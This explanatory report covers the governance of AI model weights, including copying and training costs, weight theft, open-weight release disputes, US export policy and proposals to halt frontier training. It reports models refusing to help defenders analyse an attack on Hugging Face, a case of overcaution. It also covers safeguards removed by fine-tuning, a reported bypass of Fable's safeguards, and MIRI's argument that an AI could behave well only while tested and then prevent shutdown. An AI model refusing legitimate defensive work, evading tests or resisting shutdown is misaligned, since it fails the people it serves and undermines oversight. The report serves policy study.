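# Governing copies of existing AI models and the training of new ones

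## Model weights, copies and training runs

Governments and companies that want to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence can limit who holds and runs existing models, or they can limit the training of new ones. Keeping existing models in few hands depends on computer security, rules about users, and decisions about what to publish. Limiting training requires finding out who is training what, on how many chips, and having some power to stop them. People who take the risks equally seriously still disagree about which approach matters more. Much of that disagreement stems from what a model physically is and from the very different costs of copying, running and making one.

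### What a model consists of

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. (Engineers also speak of parameters, which include the weights and a few other learned numbers.) An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than a person writing them by hand. It repeatedly adjusts the connections to make the model's mistakes smaller, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations.

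The weights are useless without the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. Together they make up the model. A product such as ChatGPT is what Bengio and colleagues call a system, which combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content. A developer can change all of these additions without changing the weights.

Inference means running a trained model to get an output, without changing its weights. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. RAND, an American research organisation, estimates an average of about four tokens for every three words in its study of how to secure model weights (RAND, 2024).

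Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, from which a language model learns to predict what comes next. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer may train the model further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training has traditionally needed less computing and more human labour than pretraining, though Bengio and colleagues find that a growing share of recent progress has come from it.

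Fine-tuning adapts an existing model by training it on additional data. The original developer can do it, and so can anyone else who has the weights.

### From exact copy to new model

An exact copy is another instance of the same weights. A modified copy is made by training those weights further, whether a small firm lightly fine-tunes them for legal drafting or a developer makes a large update that adds new abilities. A new model has weights from a new pretraining run.

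Even small changes to a model can affect its safety. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper on publicly downloadable models, that a user with the weights can fine-tune away a model's safeguards at little cost. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened the safeguards and standard tests often missed the damage. A test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about a modified copy, even if the changes were small and well-intentioned.

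The line between a large modification and a new model is partly a convention. Pretraining is a convenient place to draw it because that stage uses the most compute and is the hardest to hide. But developers also keep large models current through repeated rounds of fine-tuning, and Bengio and colleagues note that abilities can accumulate from one round to the next. After enough rounds, a developer may have a very different model without starting a new pretraining run, and a rule that covers only pretraining would not apply to it.

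### A worked example

A hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters. Like many large models, it sends each token through only part of its network, so 50 billion parameters are active for any one token. Its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

| What someone does | Calculation | Result |
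|---|---|---|
| Store the weights at 8 bits each | 1 trillion × 8 bits | 1 terabyte |
| Send them over a 10 Gbit/s link | 8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second | 800 seconds |
| Train the model | 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Process or generate one token | 2 × 50 billion | 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Spend the training compute on running the model | 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹¹ | 60 trillion tokens |

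The factors 2 and 6 come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Passing a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Dividing the training compute by the compute needed to run the model on one token cancels out the number of active parameters. By these formulas, the compute used to train a model of any size could therefore run it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

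If the training took 90 days and the same chips ran the model just as efficiently, they could generate those 60 trillion tokens in another 90 days, or about 7.7 million a second. At 100 tokens a second per copy, that is about 77,000 copies working at once. The true figure would probably be lower, since chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Still, a developer that can train a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) already has the hardware to run a great many copies of it.

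The prices show the same gap. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent per thousand, $78 million buys about 15.6 trillion tokens. Both the figures and the models are old, and Bengio and colleagues now put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Transferring a terabyte of data costs almost nothing by comparison.

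These formulas are simplifications. Storing the parameters at 16-bit precision doubles the file size to 2 terabytes and the transfer time to 1,600 seconds. The storage figure also doesn't measure the hardware needed to run a copy, which normally has to hold all trillion parameters in fast memory even though only 50 billion are active for a given token. The transfer time holds only if the sender has the whole link and nobody interferes. RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice or block. If a developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 Mbit/s, transferring the 1-terabyte file would take more than nine days.

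The running formula leaves out the compute used to refer back to earlier text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* includes this as a second term, equal to 2 × layers × length of the text × width of each layer. If the hypothetical model is an ordinary network with 65 layers, each 8,000 numbers wide, it has about 50 billion parameters. With 1,000 tokens of earlier text, the second term adds 1% to the compute per token. With 96,000 tokens it adds 100%, which reduces the 60 trillion tokens to 30 trillion. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore treats compute as proportional to model size only for short texts. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also includes a term for the model's vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this term adds under 2% here, and its share shrinks as models grow.

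The training formula drops the same terms, and it covers only one successful run. It leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments, data collection, salaries and any post-training whose tokens are not in the count. Researchers also disagree about which parameters to count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that one of the two best-known studies left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, while the other included them. The choice can change results. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent that describes how fast a model's error falls with more compute ranged from 0.065 to 0.074, depending on which of three formulas the researchers used. The choice makes little difference to the total for very large models, but it could matter to a developer whose run is just under a compute threshold,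 the amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

None of the formulas measures what a model can do, and the weights alone do not determine it. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, show that users can get more out of a trained model by using more compute when they run it, for instance by having it reason step by step. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, roughly estimates the effect. On a test of reasoning over long texts, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match the scores of models trained with ten times more compute, though this estimate rests on one benchmark and limited data. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* makes a similar point about total output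 with a stylised example. A developer that has used 10²⁶ FLOP on training and as much again on inference can double its output by using another 10²⁶ FLOP either to run twice as many copies or to train a more efficient model. The exchange works only within limits, often a few orders of magnitude, but within them a developer that cannot train a better model can make up some of the difference by running the old one more.

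### Four events that rules can address

A developer's decision to run more copies of its own model is the easiest to reverse, since it can switch the copies off the same day it changes its mind. It can also shut out particular users. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned accounts after it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Neither step undoes what a copy or a user has already done. The developer can decide to add copies alone, but chips and electricity limit how many it can run, and the cost rises in step with the number of copies. To study how much demand the world's hardware could meet, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* considers a scenario in which every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip in the world serves a single model, Kimi K2.6. There were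 about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's supply by computing speed.

Releasing the weights is also the developer's choice. The developer pays for little beyond hosting but loses exclusive control of the model. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can take it back. Özcan and colleagues write that such models come with "no undo button". Hosting sites can delete a file, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues observe that a determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a fix. Licence terms give it only weak control over how people use the model. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. A developer that wants outsiders to use its model can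 choose a reversible option, such as letting them send requests to the model, or even fine-tune it, through an interface that the developer controls.

Theft takes away the developer's choice over whether to release a model's weights. How hard the weights are to steal depends on the developer's defences. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, relaying a Financial Times story based on two unnamed sources, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. To run a stolen model, a thief needs chips for inference and knowledge of the architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might work out from the weights. The thief does not need the training data or the training compute. Theft is as irreversible as release, and it may be worse because the developer may not learn of it and the public gets none of the benefits of open access.

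How often model weights have been stolen depends on what counts as theft. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model leaked and could not be recalled, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights. The two statements are compatible if a leak by someone with legitimate access does not count as theft. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, confirmed in November 2026 that a breach a month earlier had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Incomplete models are not finished frontier models, and the breach does not prove that anyone took usable weights, but it does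 show that intruders can reach models through a supplier as well as through the developer.

Training a new frontier model takes months, hundreds of millions of dollars and a very large number of chips, so only a developer with those resources can decide to do it. The developer can reverse that decision by stopping the run halfway, or by finishing it, testing the model and deleting the weights, and lose only the money and time spent. This is true only while the model has not been put to use and nobody else has the weights, since deleting the developer's copy does not delete a stolen one.

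### The two disputes

People disagree about whether the weights and abilities of existing models should become more widely available. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, though they acknowledged that these models have "real and distinct risks", CBS News reports. Whether limiting this spread is worthwhile depends on how well developers can protect weights from theft, how soon rivals can reproduce the same abilities without them (for example by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs), and whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more.

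People disagree about whether governments or developers should restrict, pace or halt the training of new frontier models. The answer depends partly on how far tests of one model hold for its copies, how often a new training run produces abilities or behavior that its developer did not expect, and whether anyone can define and enforce a limit on training. It also depends on how much more capable existing models would become under such a limit, through post-training and heavier use of inference.

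## The dispute over limiting the spread of existing models

The dispute is about who should hold the weights of the most capable models, and how much evidence of danger should be enough to stop a developer from publishing them. Almost nobody involved wants to keep every model closed. Both sides also have money at stake. Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI earn revenue by selling access to models they control, while open-weight models create demand for Nvidia's chips well beyond the few leading developers.

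### The case for guarding the strongest weights

The developer of a closed model can build in refusals, watch for misuse and ban customers. Someone who has the weights can run the model out of the developer's sight and train the refusals away. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a word for models that no longer refuse requests. That count doesn't measure how many could help with anything dangerous.

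Bengio and colleagues accept these points in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They also find large benefits for research and for users with few resources, and they make no policy recommendations.

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that misjudges a model's dangers cannot undo the release. This argument for limiting release is the hardest to answer, because it holds even if dangerous models turn out to be rare.

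Critics reply that closed models have weak safeguards too. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that many developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface, and that researchers have removed safeguards that way for less than 20 cents. He concludes that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. He is right about the weakness, but a developer that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples a customer uploads, test the result and close the account, none of which it can do when the model is running on somebody else's computer.

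Theft would give an outsider the same freedom without the developer's consent. RAND treats weights as the asset most worth protecting because they are the product of all the developer's spending on computing, data and research. It advises developers to keep copies on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, prepare for disloyal employees, and hire outside experts to attack their defences.

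On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna warned that a theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

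He asks for evidence in his letters, but little is public. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' outputs, but that few cases of stolen weights are known. Companies have little reason to publicise a theft and may not notice one, so the small number is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. Khanna's claim about the American lead also needs qualifying. Stolen weights would give China a current model and a head start on modifying it, but not the chips or staff to train the next one. The lead would shrink for as long as the stolen model stayed competitive.

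Preventing the theft of model weights is much less controversial than restricting their release, and a government can do the first without the second. A person can want closed weights to be well guarded and still be happy for other developers to publish theirs.

Guarding American weights also does not address some dangers. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he worries most that an authoritarian government will build the world's most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. He writes that this danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and that the worst such model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services.

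### The case for letting weights spread

Three days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had released an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials were considering action against Chinese developers, and the signatories feared that this would also harm open-weight models in general.

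The first version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has 25 signatories. PPC Land counted 77 by the time Amodei replied, and Microsoft put the number above 270 on 3 August. OpenAI was missing on the first day but soon joined, while Anthropic never signed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that the world "needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models," according to Fortune (2026).

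Much of the letter is about the economic benefits of open weights, which let a hospital or a start-up adapt a model without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. Amodei agrees with most of this but disagrees with the companies' claims about safety.

The companies argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the rules are, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses first. A good example came in July 2026, before the letter was published, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the model's safeguards could not detect that the company was defending itself (the story appears in Formosa Deportiva as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*). Hugging Face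 switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", Jernite said. Claude Opus also blocked the investigators' attempts at reverse engineering, according to CBS News.

Hugging Face makes its money from open models and was among the first 25 signatories, so it isn't neutral. But the problem it describes is real, because attack and defence often require the same work, such as taking apart hostile code. A model that refuses to help with one will often refuse to help with the other.

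A developer can give trusted defenders a less restricted version of a model without publishing it. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Anthropic first released Mythos, the less restricted model behind Fable, only to selected partners so that they could secure critical software. But somebody has to choose the defenders in advance. A company that isn't on the list when an attack begins has to apply for access during the attack, while anyone can download an open-weight model at once.

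Amodei doubts that the argument carries over to biology. A capable enough model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would help the attacker far more than the defender. He presents this as a concern that needs testing, and the companies cite no evidence on biology either way. One successful defence of a computer network is weak evidence about biology. The balance between attack and defence probably differs between fields, which weakens the case for one rule for all open weights.

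The signatories also argue that openness makes models safer because many researchers can study them, find flaws and build protections. They compare this with open-source software, where anyone can read the code and spot mistakes.

The comparison is only partly sound, because nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads source code. Özcan and colleagues add that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can't reproduce those models. Researchers who have the weights can still run experiments that they couldn't run through a chat window, such as measuring what happens inside the network or checking how easily fine-tuning breaks a safeguard. Amodei rejects the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. A developer could also get much of the benefit by giving the weights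 to a limited number of outside researchers.

**Concentration of power.** The signatories warn that if only a few companies hold the best models, each becomes a single point of failure, and everyone else depends on its prices and decisions. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, applies the same argument to poorer countries. He cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), who found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the data-centre clusters that companies rent out, and only 30 of those countries offer the chips that AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 regions with such chips, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. A country without such regions can't train its own frontier model, but it can download a smaller open-weight one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own language and laws.

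One objection is that falling prices will solve the problem of dependence on foreign AI companies. The cost of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures that Gomes cites. He replies that a country with cheap access to a foreign company's model still depends on that company, and that national data would still pass through its servers. He also concedes that the open weights that give a country independence also let anyone remove the safeguards.

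Gomes mainly argues that limiting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risky activity out of sight, because people turn to unofficial channels or to providers outside Western law. His evidence comes from related subjects. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

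Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that a restriction on weights would increase total harm, because the smugglers moved hardware and the office workers mostly wanted help with their jobs. A restriction that many people evade could still keep a dangerous model from most of those who would misuse it. Gomes proposes letting weights circulate and putting the controls into chips, which would record or limit the work they do. This would require new hardware across much of the world, and he acknowledges that older chips and concerns about civil liberties are obstacles.

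Part of the dispute is over whether information can be contained at all. Alec Muffett, a security engineer, thinks protecting weights is a waste of effort. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, he calls RAND's advice good security practice for something like a staff database, but useless for something as widely wanted as frontier weights.

Muffett's main example is Unix, an operating system that belonged to the telephone company AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict licences, which people largely ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code for about twenty years. Around 1995, Linux, a free system that anyone could read and change, became a credible replacement, and the secret Unix code lost most of its value. Muffett also lists the attempts to control cryptography and to stop people copying music and films. The United States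 restricted exports of strong encryption for decades and relaxed its rules around 2000, after the software had spread anyway.

The history of Unix is a fair warning that leaks are common and that legal terms don't stop them. But Linux, which programmers wrote independently, ended Unix's dominance, and leaked code did not. Unix is therefore a better example of how rivals can make a secret worthless without stealing it. Volunteers could write an operating system on home computers, but a frontier pretraining run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an open equivalent of a frontier model appears only if somebody with that much money decides to give it away.

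Muffett is also arguing mainly about who wins commercially, and his forecast that openness would be a "massive opportunity" for China has held up well so far. The three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. But cheap, popular models can still be dangerous. Neither Unix nor encryption gave individuals much help in killing large numbers of people. If some future model does, delaying public access to it by even a year could matter a lot.

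### Who has to prove what

Amodei has said that Anthropic does not want a ban on open weights. He thinks that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate US businesses. He wants mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release (alignment means whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

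The companies behind the letter also support testing, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and oppose "premature restrictions". They therefore disagree with Amodei about timing and about what should be compulsory. Özcan and colleagues argue that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that a society may only discover after a model's release that it crossed a dangerous threshold. This is persuasive for an irreversible step, because a rule that waits for demonstrated harm would take effect after the harmful model had spread. But it doesn't settle how much suspicion should be enough for a regulator to act. If developers had to prove that no user could ever do serious harm with a model, they could publish almost nothing.

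### Releasing models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by Özcan and colleagues, takes a position between these, proposing that a model's degree of openness depend on its test results. It does not number its tiers of openness or set the thresholds between them, but it describes four outcomes.

| Outcome | Who gets the weights | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Credible evidence that the risks are low or that people can manage them |
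| Verified access | Approved researchers who meet security standards | The model exceeds a danger threshold but offers clear scientific benefits |
| Sandbox | Nobody outside; researchers use the model in a controlled environment | Useful, lower-risk research that doesn't require the weights |
| No release | Nobody | The developer can't show that any wider release is safe |

Developers and evaluators would first test what a model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as helping someone with a cyberattack. The developer could then present a safety case, with precise claims about the model, the evidence for each and the reasoning that connects them. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to develop the thresholds and methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They think most current models could stay open.

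Supporters of verified access cite medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive records only to approved researchers. But when Meta gave a model's weights only to approved researchers in 2023, someone posted them online within about a week. One careless or dishonest recipient can turn verified access to weights into open release. A sandbox avoids this problem because researchers never receive the weights, though it limits the experiments they can run.

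A harder problem is that developers can choose different thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues report that soon afterwards an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher overall than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Still, one company's caution achieves little if another releases an equivalent model. Amodei accepts that this applies to his own proposal, and writes that testing would have to be global to work and that China would have to take part. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons because China has the same interest in preventing them.

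Some developers have acted on the idea voluntarily. OpenAI promised to test a planned open-weight model under its own safety framework, then delayed the release in July 2025, citing safety concerns. No outside body oversaw the tests or could have stopped the release.

### US policy on model weights

The US government first studied the question at length in 2024, after President Biden asked for a review in his 2023 executive order on AI. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency assessed marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the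 government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule was about chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them online. This follows from the general principle that US export controls don't cover published information, but it makes little sense as a way to limit danger.

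The weight controls never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with other countries.

Thirteen months later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers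 worldwide. The government was treating the use of a model on Anthropic's computers as an export, although the weights stayed on those computers.

The government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users abilities close to those of Mythos. Anthropic called the methods simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June the government allowed some trusted US organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

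Both sides can learn from those eighteen days. The government and Anthropic were able to react to a suspected danger within hours, which would have been impossible with published weights. But customers around the world lost a tool overnight because of a decision in Washington, and Gomes and the signatories of the July letter fear this kind of dependence. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

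In August 2026 the White House prepared a voluntary review of new frontier models. It planned to exempt open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption covers open-weight models from US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If these accounts are right, the review exempts models that their developers can't withdraw after release. That is reasonable if open models are well behind the frontier and pose little danger, but it becomes harder to defend as they catch up.

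Neither the 2025 rule nor the 2026 licence requirement restricts exports of weights any longer. On 24 November 2026 a White House official told Reuters that the administration's long-standing policy was "strong support" for open-weight models. Officials are more worried about where the models come from. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report describing Chinese open-weight releases as a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent. The committees compared the releases with cheap telecoms equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought for years and then had to remove at great expense. Their first recommendations are to build a competitive American alternative and find out which models American organisations already use.

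The administration has not restricted Chinese open-weight models so far. It has discussed requiring US companies that use them to say so on their websites, three people told Reuters. Such a rule would apply to Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. It might embarrass some companies into switching suppliers, but anyone could still download the weights.

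## The dispute over limiting the training of new frontier models

Limiting who has a model's weights does not stop a developer from training a more dangerous model and running it on its own computers. Some people therefore want to halt frontier training until somebody can show that the next model will be safe. Others want developers to slow down and let outsiders check their work. The Trump administration opposes mandatory limits of either kind.

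### The case for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked AI companies to stop at once, for six months or longer, any training meant to produce a model stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

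The signatories did not ask for limits on existing models. Under their proposal, OpenAI could have kept running any number of copies of GPT-4 while companies and outside experts spent the six months writing shared safety rules for later models. No leading company paused, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a good objection to a six-month pause in 2023 but a poor one to a halt now, and Amodei doesn't use it against a halt now. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong.

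The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an indefinite halt to the training of new frontier models. Its main reason is that nobody can yet check what a new system is trying to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, made the argument at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Many different internal goals could produce the same high-scoring outputs in training, and nobody can read the goals directly from the weights. Testing has a similar limit because it also measures behaviour rather than goals. A system that can recognise a test, and whose goals differ from its developer's, has good reason to behave well until the test is over. Makers of ordinary products learn from early failures and fix the next version. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers might not get that chance with a system far more capable than people, because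 it could stop them from switching it off.

Each step of MIRI's argument is open to doubt. The goals that training produces may turn out close enough to the intended ones, or researchers may learn to read them. But if developers can't tell whether the next model will be hostile, and a mistake could be permanent, they have a serious reason to wait even without proof that it will be.

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task.) Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model described earlier took six times that much. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would stop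 developers from evading the ban by repeatedly updating an old model.

Inspectors would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and members would outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing models. The team thinks the treaty would work if governments adopted it today, but concedes that the political will is missing and that better training methods could undermine the caps.

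### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, have proposed a national halt. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. British lawmakers have a bill with a similar aim, Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

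The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed what the ban covers before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary of it, dated 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. The later definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers systems that exceed people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A model that only equals a good professional at most jobs would have fallen under the first definition but might not fall under the second.

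The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new secretary for AI would adjust each year. The Standard reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the government had fully staffed a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department had written its safety rules.

Fine-tuning is therefore covered, whereas the 2023 letter didn't mention it. This prevents developers from getting around the limit by repeatedly updating a model, but a blanket rule would also stop them from repairing a released model's safeguards through further training.

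Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which was released in early 2023, so the pause would cover new models trained with as little as half that compute. The hypothetical model in the worked example would fall just below the threshold.

The pause has no end date either. Its length would depend on how quickly the president and Congress staffed and funded the department, which would give opponents of AI a reason to delay and supporters a reason to hurry the safety rules.

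After the pause, a company could build advanced AI only with a federal charter, and regulators would have unrestricted access to its staff, facilities and systems, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the company would have to submit its plans before development and get the department's approval before public deployment. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it unusable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

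Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain rules could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", under which a court or regulator would force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The government could also seize and destroy the technology. Sanders told reporters he had modelled the penalties on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

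The most contentious part of the bill concerns six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. No person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. It adds that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate research and to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list.

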